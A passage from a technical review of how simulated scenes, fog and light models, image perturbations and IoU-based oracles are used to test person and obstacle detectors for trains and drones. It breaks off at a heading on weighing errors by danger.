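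| Situation | Distance | Visible length | Pixels at focal length 4,000 | Pixels at focal length 960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train, 100 km/h, person standing | 551 m | 1.7 m | 12 | 3 |
| Train, 160 km/h, person standing | 1,411 m | 1.7 m | 5 | 1 |
| Drone looking straight down, person standing | 50 m | 0.5 m | 40 | 10 |
| Drone looking straight down, person standing | 100 m | 0.5 m | 20 | 5 |
| Drone looking straight down, person lying | 100 m | 1.7 m | 68 | 16 |

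With the wide camera, no detector could recognise a person at the braking distance of a fast train, however good the scene. Lidar, the laser scanner that many test trains carry, does not reach that far either. *LiDAR-Guided Monocular 3D Object Detection for Long-Range Railway Monitoring* (2025) gives it a range of 250 to 500 metres, while braking distances can be up to 1,000 metres. *Local and Global Information in Obstacle Detection on Railway Tracks* (2023) proposes a zoom camera on a movable platform. Doubling the focal length doubles the person's height in pixels but roughly halves the width of the view, so the platform has to keep the camera pointed at the track.

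According to *OSDaR23* (2023), which describes a set of real railway recordings, train drivers detect a person at a median distance of 240 metres, or 400 metres if the person wears a safety jacket. A train that starts braking from 100 kilometres per hour at 240 metres is still moving at about 75 kilometres per hour when it reaches the person. A late detection still has some value because it lowers the speed of impact and gives time for a warning. *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (2023) assumes that a motorist stuck on the track can hear the horn from 350 metres and may escape. Testers should therefore place obstacles at many distances, not only at the braking distance.

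Detectors become less accurate well before objects shrink to 12 pixels. *SynRailObs* (2025) reports results for four detectors trained on railway images with pasted-in obstacles. Their mean AP was between 69 and 74 per cent for obstacles within 15 metres, but only 42 to 48 per cent between 60 and 75 metres. At the test site, an obstacle 70 metres away measured less than 20 pixels. The training data also contained few distant obstacles, which may have contributed to the drop.

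### Boxes from known positions

The simulator can compute the ground truth with the same proportion. Suppose the camera sits 3.5 metres above the rails and points straight ahead, with a focal length of 4,000 pixels, and a person stands on the track at 551 metres. The feet are 3.5 metres lower than the camera, so they appear 4,000 × 3.5 ÷ 551 = 25.4 pixels below the image centre. The top of the head is 1.8 metres lower than the camera, so it appears 13.1 pixels below the centre. If the shoulders are 0.5 metres wide, the true box is 12.3 pixels tall and 3.6 pixels wide. In practice, software projects all the points of the person's mesh and draws the box around the outermost ones.

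This box covers the whole person, even behind a wall. Many tools avoid the problem by rendering each scene a second time as an ID image, in which every object has its own flat colour without light or shadow. A script then finds the smallest rectangle around each colour, so the box covers only the part the camera can see.

A detector's score depends on whether the labels box only the visible part of a person or the whole body. If a platform edge hides the lower two thirds of a person, the box around the visible part is a third as tall as the box around the whole body, and their IoU is 0.33. If the label is the smaller box, a detector that correctly infers the whole body from the head and chest would fail the usual threshold of 0.5. Testers have to know which kind of box the detector learned to draw and label their scenes the same way.

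Developers also need to decide how to treat people who are barely visible. Laux, Schirmer and colleagues (2022), in *Build Your Own Training Data*, faced this problem at the German Aerospace Center. Their unmanned helicopter drops relief supplies and must not release them while anyone is close to the drop area. Using the game engine Unreal and its plug-in AirSim, they scattered people from a stock of 161 models through virtual parks and mountains and photographed them from 30 to 60 metres up. In the ID images, people were white and everything else was black. A program grouped the white pixels into clusters, drew a box around each and discarded the smallest clusters. Two people who overlap in the image form one cluster, so they share a box.

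Many of the people stood behind trees or in deep shadow. The group tried to measure how visible each one was by rendering the scene again without people and comparing the two pictures. This failed because shadows and moving leaves also differed between the renderings. Comparing ID images would avoid the problem with shadows. If a person fills 40 pixels when alone in the scene and 10 with everything else in place, a quarter of the person is visible. But the leaves would have to stay still between renderings, and an unobstructed person in deep shadow would count as fully visible.

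The detector performed worse after training on the difficult images. When trained on real photographs, it got 30 per cent of its results fully correct and 33 per cent wrong. After further training on the synthetic images, it got 24 per cent fully correct and 72 per cent wrong. The test set had only 81 images, two thirds of them synthetic, and Laux and colleagues call the result inconclusive. They suggest that difficult images may still be useful for testing. Such tests require a record of how visible each person is, because missing someone whom no camera could pick out is not a fault of the detector.

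### What a drone's viewpoint does to detection

When a script sets the camera positions and generates the labels, a tester can photograph the same person from thousands of places. In *Validation of object detection in UAV-based images using synthetic data*, Lee, Conover and colleagues (2022) did this in a virtual desert built with the Unity game engine. The camera circled a person at ten heights from 5 to 50 metres and on six radii from 5 to 30 metres, taking a picture every 2 degrees under four positions of the sun. This produced 10 × 6 × 180 × 4 = 43,200 images. The group repeated the procedure for eight characters, each standing, squatting and lying face down, for a total of about a million images.

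It ran three detectors of the time, Tiny-YOLO, YOLOv3 and RetinaNet, and computed the AP50 for every combination of height and radius. All three did badly when the camera was high up and close to the centre of the circle, looking almost straight down. At a given height, detection improved as the camera moved outwards, even though it also moved farther from the person. The detectors found squatting people less often than standing ones. Away from the overhead view, they did much worse on people lying down. Poor light also lowered the scores. RetinaNet, which needs the most computing power, did best overall.

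Lee and colleagues attribute the weakness from above to the training data, which were photographs taken at ground level. This is plausible, but geometry could also explain it. At a height of 50 metres and a radius of 5 metres, the camera looks down along the body, so a standing person's 1.7 metres appear as only 0.17 metres. At a radius of 30 metres, they appear as 0.87 metres, five times as much, although the distance grows by only 16 per cent. The wider radius therefore makes the view more like the training photographs and also makes the person larger in the image. To separate the two effects, a tester would have to change the focal length so that the person always fills the same number of pixels.

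The result for people lying down is easier to interpret. From above, they take up more of the image than people standing, so small size can't explain the low scores. Lee and colleagues attribute them to a posture that is rare in the training photographs.

The three detectors are now outdated, and the person was always in the middle of the image, against the same desert. The design is still useful because it shows the conditions in which detection fails. The virtual images alone could not show whether the same pattern holds in real flights, so several members of the group helped to collect matching photographs. *Archangel* (Shen, Lee and colleagues, 2022) combines 4.4 million synthetic images with real drone footage of people and of mannequins in the same three postures, and records the drone's position and each target's posture. Mannequins stood in for people partly because of safety rules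 and partly because a person cannot hold a squat for a whole flight. When the group trained small detectors further on a balanced mix of real and synthetic images, detection of people lying down improved the most.

### Fully modelled worlds

A railway scene takes longer to set up than a single person in a desert because it needs kilometres of landscape. D'Amico and colleagues built their scene in Unreal Engine 5 from public maps. The tracks, roads and land use came from OpenStreetMap, and the ground heights from the Bavarian mapping agency's BayernAtlas. A program placed these elements in a landscape of 4 by 4 kilometres. The 3D models of track parts, trees and rocks came from online shops. Two cameras 3.5 metres above the ground recorded the journey in both directions, in morning, afternoon and evening light and in rain and fog.

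Everything in such a world can be adjusted, including the track, so this is the most flexible way to build scenes. It also depends the most on which 3D models are available. The Hamburg simulation used only stationary objects, because moving ones were hard to animate and the computers already had trouble running the simulation. A shortage of 3D models further limited its choice of scenes, and the team has not yet compared the images with real ones.

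People are especially hard to model well. Diaz and colleagues added level crossings to SynDRA and used it to train a lidar-based detector for real railway scenes. For finding pedestrians, training on real recordings from road traffic worked better than training on the virtual scenes, and combining the two worked best. The group attributes the weaker result from the virtual scenes partly to their pedestrians, whose shapes lack detail. If a detector misses such a figure, the tester should first try a better model of a person.

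Backgrounds also repeat. At 100 kilometres per hour, a train crosses a 4-kilometre world in under two and a half minutes. D'Amico and colleagues used only 50 images from each of their four landscapes for training, because larger samples contained many near-identical frames. Drone datasets also repeat backgrounds. *FlyAwareV2* (2025), made with a modified version of the driving simulator CARLA, has 24,000 scenes, each in four kinds of weather and from three altitudes, but they come from eight environments. If one environment contains a bush that the detector mistakes for a person, the mistake can recur in thousands of images and look like a general weakness.

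Simplified physics is another weak point. D'Amico and colleagues move their train with a simple equation for its speed and keep the cameras level with the ground. A real train shakes, and it dips when it brakes. At a focal length of 4,000 pixels, a tilt of 0.1 degrees shifts the image by 7 pixels, more than half the height of the person 551 metres away. Such movement can blur a distant object or make it jump between frames, so a camera that moves smoothly along the track gives the detector an easier task.

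Drone simulators offer a choice between realistic flight and realistic pictures. *Simulated Photorealistic Deep Learning Framework and Workflows to Accelerate Computer Vision* (Alvey, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) recommended that users who only need images along a planned path render them directly in Unreal Engine, which gives the best quality. AirSim can simulate flight and makes it easy to record the drone's position, but its pictures were less realistic. It also has a mode in which the camera jumps from place to place without simulated flight. Laux and colleagues used this mode and tilted the camera at random by up to 15 degrees, which varies the view but does not reproduce how a drone leans into the wind.

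### A recorded route with added traffic

Engineers can also build the scene from recordings of real surroundings. The railway concept of Wild and colleagues has five steps. First, an ordinary train with a driver and a full set of sensors records the line. Second, software turns the recordings into a labelled map with 3D models of all stationary objects. Third, engineers or a program divide the route into situations such as open track, stations and level crossings. Fourth, they use Traffic Sequence Charts and a solver to generate test cases with moving objects for each situation. Finally, they combine the results into a verdict on the whole line and a list of its weak spots.

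The argument for recording is that a scene's layout can matter more than how realistic it looks. Wild and colleagues cite a study of road scenes built from German and American maps, in which detectors did much worse when features such as lane width differed between training and test, and this mattered more than the realism of the images. They also warn that 3D worlds generated from incomplete maps give poor results. For drones, *PiLoT* (2026) shows how much can be done with existing recordings. It loads Google's 3D map tiles into Unreal Engine and has rendered over 1.1 million images of 82 regions, with views down to vertical. The images are used to train drones to work out where they are, so a test of person detection would still have to add people.

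Wild and colleagues derive nine requirements for such a simulator. Its scenes must cover the whole ODD and match maps of the real line. Its physics must be realistic, because perception software often predicts where an object will be next and may discard one that moves impossibly. All simulated sensors, including railway equipment such as the antenna that reads balises (position markers between the rails), must record the same events. Models from different suppliers need a common interface, and the system under test must be able to improve its view, for example by switching on a lamp.

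The remaining requirements are that the evaluation account for uncertainty in the sensor data and measure how much the train's representation of its surroundings differs from the ground truth. It must also check that confidence scores are calibrated. For example, about 90 per cent of the objects reported with a confidence of 0.9 should be correct.

No existing simulator meets all nine, and the group has not yet built one that does. It suggests a data standard from the car industry as the common interface, but that standard has no object classes for balises, switches or railway signals. Recording also has a drawback, because the textures contain the light of the day the train passed. If a tester moves the virtual sun, the old shadows remain on the ground next to the new ones. Cars parked by the line during the recording also become part of the scenery.

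### Virtual obstacles in real footage

The third approach keeps the real images and renders only the obstacle. The simplest version pastes objects cut from photographs onto railway pictures, but the size is often wrong and the result works only for single frames. *OSDaR-AR* (Nesti, D'Amico and colleagues, 2026) places rendered objects into moving footage from OSDaR23. Its software merges the lidar scans of a journey and finds the track, platforms and poles in them. It then builds a crude copy of the place in Unreal Engine, with flat planes for platforms and stretched boxes for poles. An engineer puts a virtual object, such as a cow, on the copied track, and a virtual camera follows the real camera's path. For each frame, the engine renders the object and a mask of the pixels it covers, and the software copies those pixels into the real image. The mask also supplies the label.

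A filmed background is as realistic as possible, but it limits the tester to journeys that somebody has filmed. Only three of the 45 sequences in OSDaR23 show a train moving for 100 frames. Nesti and colleagues placed six objects in each, one at a time, including a person, a fallen tree and an Indian elephant. This gave them 18 sequences and 1,800 frames, but only three backgrounds. In a fully modelled world, they could also have moved the camera or the track.

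The obstacle also has to stay in place as the train approaches, which requires the exact position of the real camera in every frame. To measure the error, the group hand-marked a fixed point in each sequence, such as the corner of a sign, and compared it with its position in the rendered image. With the train's recorded positions, the average error ranged from 31 to 89 pixels. Correcting these positions to follow the track reduced the range to 19 to 77 pixels, though some of the remaining error may come from the hand marking. The group can shift the obstacle to compensate for a measured error. Without that shift, an error of 19 pixels is tolerable for a cow just ahead of the train, but at 551 metres and a focal length of 4,000 pixels, the whole track is only about 10 pixels wide, so an obstacle meant to stand on it could appear well to one side. The box would still fit the obstacle, but the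 image would no longer show the scene the test was meant to cover.

To make the obstacle blend in, the software matches its brightness to the footage and blurs it according to its distance. The group found a simple blur sufficient, although real blur also depends on exposure time and the train's speed. Shadows are harder to get right because the mask covers only the object. The final image therefore omits the shadow a cow would cast on the ballast, which could be longer than the cow when the sun is low.

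## Varying weather, light and camera faults

Detectors perform best in clear daylight. To find out where they fail, testers add perturbations (controlled disturbances such as fog, darkness or blur) and strengthen them step by step. They can alter the 3D scene before rendering it or apply a filter to the rendered image. Filters are quicker and also work on real photographs, but filters that imitate weather and light often produce images that no camera would record.

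### Disturbances of the scene and of the image

Fog, rain, snow, low sun and night change the scene, and their effect on an object's appearance depends on its distance, its surroundings and the direction of the light. A simulator has this information, which a finished image lacks because it contains only colours. Blur, noise, dirt on the lens and compression arise in the camera or in the software that processes its images, so a filter applied to the finished image can imitate them more faithfully than weather or light.

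| Disturbance | Best place to simulate it | What a simple filter on the finished image gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 3D scene, or image with distances | Near and far objects fade equally |
| Rain | 3D scene | Streaks fall, but the ground stays dry |
| Snow | 3D scene | Flakes fall, but rails and ground stay bare |
| Low sun | 3D scene | Shadows keep their old length and direction |
| Night | 3D scene, then sensor noise | Lamps stay off, and noon shadows remain |
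| Vibration | Moving virtual camera | The image blurs but does not jump between frames |
| Poor focus | Image with distances | Near and far objects blur equally |
| Dirt or drops on the lens | Image | Little, if they stay in place from frame to frame |
| Noise | Image | Dark areas get too little noise if its strength ignores the light |
| Compression | Image | Little, if the settings match the real camera's |

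A filter that draws rain streaks over an image of a dry street leaves out the effects of puddles. *Data generation using simulation technology to improve perception mechanism of autonomous vehicles* (2022), a paper on road vehicles, points out that light reflected from puddles can confuse a detector and strengthen lens flare. *SCOPE* (2024), a synthetic road data set, also adds rain after rendering, but it uses the distance of every pixel, supplied by the driving simulator CARLA, so that the length of each streak fits its distance and the camera's shutter speed and focal length. It also adds drops on the windscreen or lens. A generative model can also add the weather while preserving the layout, as *RailSyn* (2026) does for railway images.

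Whether a filter can reproduce the blur from camera movement depends on how the camera moves. If a camera with a focal length of 4,000 pixels turns at 10 degrees per second during an exposure of 1/100 of a second, the image smears by 7 pixels. The smear is nearly the same across the image, so a filter can reproduce it. When a drone flies sideways at 15 metres per second, the smear depends on distance. With the same focal length and exposure, a camera that looks straight down blurs the ground by 12 pixels from 50 metres up but by only 6 from 100 metres. A filter with one blur length for the whole image would be wrong wherever roofs or trees are much closer to the camera than the ground is.

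### How fog hides distant objects

Most simulated fog follows the Koschmieder model, which mixes an object's colour with the colour of the fog:

observed colour = J·t + A·(1−t), with t = exp(−βd)

J is the object's colour in clear air, A is the colour of the fog, and t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. The distance d is in metres, and β measures how strongly each metre of fog scatters light. If two surfaces are equally far away, the fog adds the same amount of A to both. The difference between them shrinks from J₁ − J₂ to (J₁ − J₂)·t, so t is also the share of contrast that remains.

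Visibility is commonly defined as the distance at which 2 per cent of the contrast remains. Setting exp(−βd) to 0.02 gives a β of about 3.9 divided by the visibility. At a visibility of 500 metres, β is about 0.0078 per metre. The table shows how much contrast remains at the distances used earlier for the drone and for trains braking from 100 and 160 kilometres per hour.

| Distance | Visibility 200 m | Visibility 500 m | Visibility 2,000 m |
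|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m (drone) | 14% | 46% | 82% |
| 551 m (train, 100 km/h) | less than 0.01% | 1.3% | 34% |
| 1,411 m (train, 160 km/h) | less than 0.01% | less than 0.01% | 6% |

Suppose a person's jacket has a brightness of 200 on a linear scale from 0 to 255, and the background has 80. In fog with 500 metres of visibility, the difference of 120 shrinks to 55 for the drone and to less than 2 for the train at 551 metres. The drone's detector still has a fair chance. Ordinary sensor noise can hide a difference of less than 2, so the train's camera records almost nothing that a detector could use.

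A fog filter that ignores distance applies the same t to the whole image. If a tester sets t to 46 per cent, the person 551 metres away keeps 34 times as much contrast as in real fog, and the detector may pass a test that it should fail. The error is largest for a train's camera, which faces hundreds of metres of track. It is small for a drone's camera pointed straight down at flat ground, because everything in the image is about equally far away.

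*Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) adds ten levels of fog to real videos from ground cameras that watch for drones, so here the drone is the object to detect. Because the videos contain no distances, the filter puts the thickest fog in the middle of the image. The mean AP over several IoU thresholds fell from 0.567 in clear air to 0.373 at the lightest fog level, 0.188 at the third and 0.022 at the tenth. About 70 per cent of the loss had occurred by the third level, which would not have been visible if only clear air and thick fog had been compared. The remaining boxes were accurate, with a mean IoU of about 0.75, so the detector mostly missed drones rather than misplacing them.

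The group then repeated the test with the fog spread evenly over the image, using the average depth from the first test. The curve had a similar shape, but the AP at the thickest level was 0.114 instead of 0.022. The early loss therefore seems real, but the exact scores depend on where the filter puts the fog. Small drones lost 96.0 per cent of their AP and large ones 97.5 per cent, although Levy Birkental and colleagues had expected small drones to lose the most. In real fog, a drone that looks small is usually far away, with more fog in front of it. The filter did not account for this, so the experiment could not show the effect.

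### Changing one condition at a time

In a controlled sweep, the tester changes one scene parameter and keeps the rest fixed. For example, a simulator can render the same person on the same track as fog reduces visibility from 5,000 to 100 metres. If the detector stops detecting the person when visibility reaches 700 metres, the fog caused the failure.

Film crews cannot change the light or weather while keeping the rest of a scene exactly the same. If a drone flies the same route at noon and at dusk, people and cars will have moved. Testers can use filters to vary the noise or compression in a real photograph without changing its content, but they cannot move the sun or raise the camera. A simulator allows both, but testers still have to save the position of every object and check that it is unchanged in the next rendering.

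Khose, Pal and colleagues (2025) built *SKYSCENES*, an early set of drone images for such comparisons. Using CARLA, they chose 70 viewpoints in each of eight virtual towns and rendered each viewpoint in five conditions and from 12 combinations of height and angle, for a total of 33,600 images. The models they tested do segmentation, assigning a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes. The score is the pixel-level IoU averaged over all classes.

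A model trained on clear noon images scored 73.9 per cent on such images, 73.6 under cloud, 70.0 in rain and 71.2 at sunset, but only 35.6 at night. A model trained on night images scored 70.4 at night, so the dark images still contained most of the information needed, but the first model had not learned to use it. Changing the surroundings had a similarly large effect. A model trained in towns scored 73.2 there and 39.0 in the countryside.

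For the viewpoint, Khose and colleagues trained a model on images from 35 metres up with the camera tilted down by 45 degrees, and tested it on all 12 combinations:

| Height | Level view (0°) | 45° | 60° | Straight down (90°) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 48.5 | 50.7 | 45.2 | 42.2 |
| 35 m | 50.5 | 55.7 | 57.1 | 52.2 |
| 60 m | 45.3 | 49.8 | 50.4 | 44.6 |

The scores change less with height and angle than between day and night. This is consistent with Lee and colleagues' earlier finding that detectors often miss people seen from above, because the mean covers all classes, and roads and buildings are still easy to recognise from overhead when a person has shrunk to a few pixels. The group varied height and angle slightly at random to imitate real flight, so the viewpoints are approximate. The model, DAFormer, dates from 2022, and its scores are now mainly of historical interest.

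Pandat, Muvva and colleagues (2026), in *SimD3*, apply the same idea to severity by rendering identical scenes of flying drones in Unreal Engine 5 with fog settings from 2 to 12 per cent and snow settings from 5 to 55 per cent. In their first tests, detectors did notably worse in fog and snow, but they give no scores for each level. Because a drone can vanish in such fog, a tester should also record how much each drone still contrasts with its background.

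### What image filters have shown

The broadest comparison of filters comes from research on road vehicles. In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) found 38 categories of image perturbation in the literature, including noise, blur, weather, distortion and colour changes. They dropped those that made an image invalid for driving, for example by turning it upside down, and kept 32. They increased the strength of each perturbation until they could no longer understand the scene themselves, then divided the range below that point into five levels.

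The first test used a segmentation model with a mean IoU of 0.66 on undisturbed images. Averaged over five strength levels, scattered black and white pixels reduced this to 0.41, the fog filter to 0.56 and the snow filter only to 0.64. The same model scored 0.37 when the simulator rendered fog in the scene, and 0.39 in rendered rain. The filter and the rendered fog were not matched in strength, so this does not prove that the fog filter is too weak. However, only the filter's stronger levels lowered the score as much as the rendered fog did, so a tester who relied on the filter's average would have underestimated the effect of the rendered fog.

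The second test ran a lane-keeping system in two driving simulators. With the snow filter, the car completed 30 per cent of its runs in one simulator and 96 per cent in the other. With the contrast filter, it completed 90 per cent in the first and 52 per cent in the second. A disturbance that is harmless in one test can be serious in another, so a ranking from road vehicles is a poor guide to which disturbances matter for a train or drone.

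In *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, Pettersen and Zhu (2026) look for the strength of a disturbance at which detection first fails, whereas most benchmarks test a few fixed strengths. They applied seven filters to 100 images, 60 of them from dashboard cameras: fog, rain, snow, shadow, sun flare, brightness and darkness. They raised the strength of each filter in steps of 2.5 per cent until the detector's best detection differed from the one on the undisturbed image. The score is the average strength at which this happened across all images, so a higher score means a more robust detector. Over all seven conditions, Faster R-CNN scored 71.9 per cent, YOLOv11s 43.5, YOLOv5s 43.0 and Detectron2 39.6.

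Pettersen and Zhu suggest using such scores as operating limits. Faster R-CNN scored 70 per cent in fog, so they consider it dangerous to rely on the detector above that level. But this is an average, and the detector failed on some images in much thinner fog, so a safe limit would have to be close to the level at which the weakest images fail. In snow, confidence dropped sharply at the first step and then rose again as the snow got heavier. In rain, it fell abruptly at about 40 and 60 per cent. All the detectors showed these jumps, which suggests a fault in the filters.

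The results for darkness are the most doubtful. The detectors kept working until the image was about 90 per cent dark, but Vinaykumar and Kamasani found the opposite for drones in *AegisBench* (2026). They tested three detectors on two collections of real aerial photographs of people, using a filter that reduces the light, adds a blue tint and then adds noise that is relatively stronger in darker images. When the filter cut the light to about 1/22 of its original level, every detector's recall fell to zero on both collections. The people in these photographs are small, which makes them harder to detect than a nearby car. Noise may also contribute to the difference, because a filter that only lowers brightness leaves a clean image. Vinaykumar and Kamasani have not yet tested brightness and noise separately.

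They also ran one of the detectors on 300 real drone photographs taken at dusk or at night, and it found 2 of the 759 people in them. This is consistent with the filter's result, but the photographs show city streets, and the detector was trained on staged rescue scenes. Without daytime photographs of the same streets, it is unclear how much of the failure was due to darkness.

Engineers can run their own sweeps with the Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK), an open-source package from the software company Kitware. RichardWebster and Veenhuis give a drone example in *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data*. They use one aerial photograph in which a small YOLOv11 model finds 5 people, 15 cars, 2 trucks and a motorcycle. They treat these detections as the ground truth, add 30 levels of haze and compute the AP50 at each level. The AP50 falls almost steadily and reaches zero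 at a haze factor of about 2.5. The model already misses the small and distant objects at a factor of 1. Because the reference is the model's own output, the test measures only what haze changes, and a person the model missed in the clear photograph never counts as a miss.

In the tutorial, objects in the foreground stay detectable longest as the fog thickens. The tutorial attributes this to a map of distances that makes the fog thickest at the horizon, but the published code does not pass such a map to the tool, which then applies the same distance everywhere. The foreground objects may stay detectable longer because they are larger. NRTK's *Haze Simulation Module* describes the tool as an approximation for early screening. In a virtual scene, a tester can avoid the missing distances by supplying the simulator's exact ones.

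In a second sweep, RichardWebster and Veenhuis put up to 275 water drops on the lens. The result depends on where the drops land, so they recommend repeating the test with several random patterns. The toolkit also covers vibration, poor focus, air turbulence, lens distortion and sensor noise. Some of these functions model the lens and sensor physically, so engineers can estimate, for example, how much vibration a detector tolerates before the drone needs a stabilised camera.

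In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) studied whether filters can at least identify the more robust of two models for road scenes. They ran many segmentation models on filtered photographs and on real photographs taken in bad weather or at night, then correlated the scores, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.867 for snow, although the filtered images look quite unlike real snow, but only 0.349 for fog. It was 0.270 between the brightness filter and real night, which is unsurprising because that filter makes images brighter. Scores averaged over 15 filters had a correlation of 0.759 with scores in the real conditions. Filters can therefore help to choose a generally robust model, but a good score on a fog filter is weak evidence that a model copes with real fog.

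### Conditions that occur together

A detector can fail when two conditions occur together, even if it handles each one separately. For example, the jacket described earlier differs from its background by 120 levels of brightness, and the sensor has noise of about 5 levels. Fog reduces the difference to 55, and dusk with an eighth of the light reduces it to 15, so the jacket still stands out in either condition alone. In fog at dusk, the difference is about 7, barely more than the noise. Brightening the image afterwards does not help, because it also amplifies the noise.

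The colour of fog also depends on the light. At night, fog is dark except around lamps, where it glows, and when the sun is low, fog is brightest in the sun's direction. A daytime fog filter applied to a night image adds an unrealistic pale grey haze. A simulator that computes fog and light together avoids this.

When testers combine filters, they should apply them in the order the disturbances arise: weather, drops on the lens, blur, noise and compression. If they add fog after noise, with the transmission t at 46 per cent, the fog also reduces the noise from 5 levels to 2.3, so the detector gets a less noisy image than a real camera would deliver.

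Few published tests combine these conditions. SkyScenes has rain at noon and a clear night but no rainy night. AegisBench applies its disturbances one at a time, although a real flood at night combines several, as Vinaykumar and Kamasani point out. Testing every combination requires too many images as conditions are added, but engineers can cover every pair of levels from different conditions or let a search algorithm choose the combinations.

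On the railway, weather affects other sensors as well as the camera. The survey *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (Yan and Bengtsson, 2026) describes how each type of sensor has its own weaknesses in bad weather and how systems combine sensors to compensate. To test such a system, the simulator has to apply the same fog or rain to every sensor. If only the camera image is foggy, the laser scanner will find the obstacle too easily.

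### Keeping severity within the ODD

An ODD might allow operation down to a visibility of 500 metres, while a simulator offers a fog setting of 8 per cent. To find out what visibility that setting represents, a tester can place a black and white board in the virtual scene, 100 metres from the camera, and measure its contrast with and without fog. If 46 per cent of the contrast survives, the visibility is 500 metres, defined as the distance at which 2 per cent of the contrast is left. The ODD has to state which definition it uses, because meteorologists often use the distance at which 5 per cent of the light is left. Fog with a visibility of 500 metres is thinner by that definition, and 3.7 per cent of the contrast survives at 551 metres instead of 1.3 per cent.

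Published results can be converted in the same way if they include physical units. The three smoke levels in AegisBench have average t values of about 70, 45 and 25 per cent. For a drone 100 metres from the ground, these correspond to visibilities of roughly 1,090, 490 and 280 metres. With a limit of 500 metres, the first level is inside the ODD, the second is almost exactly at its edge and the third is outside. The ten fog levels of Levy Birkental and colleagues cannot be converted because their distances are not in metres.

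A sweep can also help set a limit that depends on another parameter, such as a train's top speed in fog. The train that needs 551 metres to stop from 100 kilometres per hour needs only 88 from 40. In fog with 500 metres of visibility, an object 88 metres away keeps half its clear-air contrast. If a sweep shows that the detector needs a fifth of that clear-air contrast, the detector works up to 206 metres in this fog, which is the braking distance from about 61 kilometres per hour. The ODD could then allow the train to run at up to 60 kilometres per hour in such fog, with some margin for reaction time.

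The severity of a simulated camera fault has to fit the size of the objects in the image. Vinaykumar and Kamasani scaled their blur to the size of the image, so the strongest level smeared one collection of photographs by 100 pixels and the other by 16. Most of the people in both collections were between about 32 and 96 pixels across. Recall was almost zero in the first collection and between 0.33 and 0.48 in the second. The longer smear is enough to explain the difference, although the first collection also shows people from higher up. At a focal length of 4,000 pixels and an exposure of 1/100 of a second, a smear of 100 pixels requires the camera to turn at about 143 degrees per second. If the drone's camera mount never turns that fast, the failure lies outside the operational design domain (ODD).

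Lambertenghi and colleagues set severity by eye, which ensures that a person can still understand the scene, but not that the system may operate in those conditions. Each disturbance also needs its own severity sweep, because two disturbances that leave the same contrast can differ in how hard they are for a detector. At their strongest levels, smoke and dust in AegisBench leave almost the same overall image contrast, yet YOLOv11 found 39 per cent of the people in smoke and 6 per cent in dust.

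Testers can also go slightly beyond the operational design domain (ODD), as long as they report those results separately. For example, a detector that works at the ODD's visibility limit of 500 metres but fails at 480 has almost no margin if the fog thickens before the train can slow down.

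## Deciding that the detector has failed, and under which conditions

Once the detector has run on a set of virtual scenes, engineers have the boxes it predicted and the true boxes from the simulator. They need a test oracle, a rule for deciding whether the output on an image is a failure. They also need a way to get from single failures to failure points. The detector may miss a person in one foggy scene for reasons specific to that scene, so engineers need to test more scenes to find out whether fog is the problem.

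### Matching boxes to objects

The standard oracle goes through the detector's boxes from most to least confident. It pairs each box with the true box of the same class that it overlaps most, provided the IoU reaches a threshold and that true box is not already paired. Unpaired detector boxes count as false alarms, and unpaired objects count as misses. Suppose three people stand near a track and the detector outputs four boxes. The first overlaps person A with an IoU of 0.8, the second also overlaps A with an IoU of 0.6, the third overlaps person B with an IoU of 0.55, and the fourth surrounds a signal post. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector has found A and B and missed C. The box around the post is a false alarm, and so is the second box on A, because A is already paired with the first.

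At a threshold of 0.6, the detector would have missed B as well. Averaging the AP over several thresholds, usually from 0.5 to 0.95 (*Towards Large-Scale Small Object Detection*, 2022), avoids the need to choose one. But to decide whether the detector failed on a single image, the tester needs one threshold and has to choose it before seeing the results.

The oracle also needs a rule for objects that are too small or too well hidden to count. In RAIL-BENCH, the railway benchmark of Bätz and colleagues, the easy level includes only objects that fill at least 2,500 square pixels and are less than a quarter hidden. The moderate level starts at 900 square pixels, and the hard level includes every object. If a detector finds an object outside a level's limits, the oracle ignores the box instead of counting it as correct or false. The best detector they tested had a mean AP of 39.6 per cent at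 the easy level, 30.4 at the moderate level and 20.8 at the hard level.

With the train camera described earlier, which has a focal length of 4,000 pixels, a standing person fills at least 900 square pixels only within about 120 metres. At 551 metres, the braking distance from 100 kilometres per hour, the same person fills about 44 square pixels and counts only at the hard level. A good score at the other two levels is therefore no evidence that the detector finds people in time for a fast train to stop.

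### Why overlap is a harsh test for small objects

The box of 20 by 40 pixels from the earlier example still passes, with an IoU of 0.6, when it is 5 pixels too far to the side. After the same shift, a box of 8 by 16 pixels shares only 3 × 16 = 48 square pixels with the true box. The two boxes together cover 128 + 128 − 48 = 208 square pixels, so the IoU is 0.23, and the oracle records both a miss and a false alarm. Errors in size have a similar effect. For the small object, a box that is one pixel too large on every side has an IoU of 128 ÷ 180 = 0.71, which is below a threshold of 0.75.

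On a railway, this judgement can be wrong. The person 551 metres away is less than 4 pixels wide, so a box that is 5 pixels too far to one side does not overlap the true box. But 5 pixels at that distance are only 0.7 metres. If the person is standing in the middle of the track, the predicted position is still between the rails, and the train should still brake. *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* warns that IoU could mislead developers of such systems. It adds that even a three-dimensional version would have to account for the direction of the error. An error across the track can place an obstacle outside the train's path, whereas a small error along the track hardly matters.

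One remedy is a measure of overlap that adapts to the object's size. *Rethinking Intersection Over Union for Small Object Detection in Few-Shot Regime* (2023) proposes a variant of IoU that falls more slowly as a box shifts, especially when the box is small. Another remedy is to measure the error in metres. Bätz and colleagues do this for rails, setting the permitted error as a share of the track width. A tenth of the width, for example, is about 16 centimetres at any distance, although a minimum in pixels applies far away. A tester could treat obstacles similarly and accept any detection within 1 metre of the true position on the ground. Under any looser rule, a false alarm close to a missed person can count as a detection, so it helps to check how many verdicts change when the rule is loosened.

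### Weighing errors by danger

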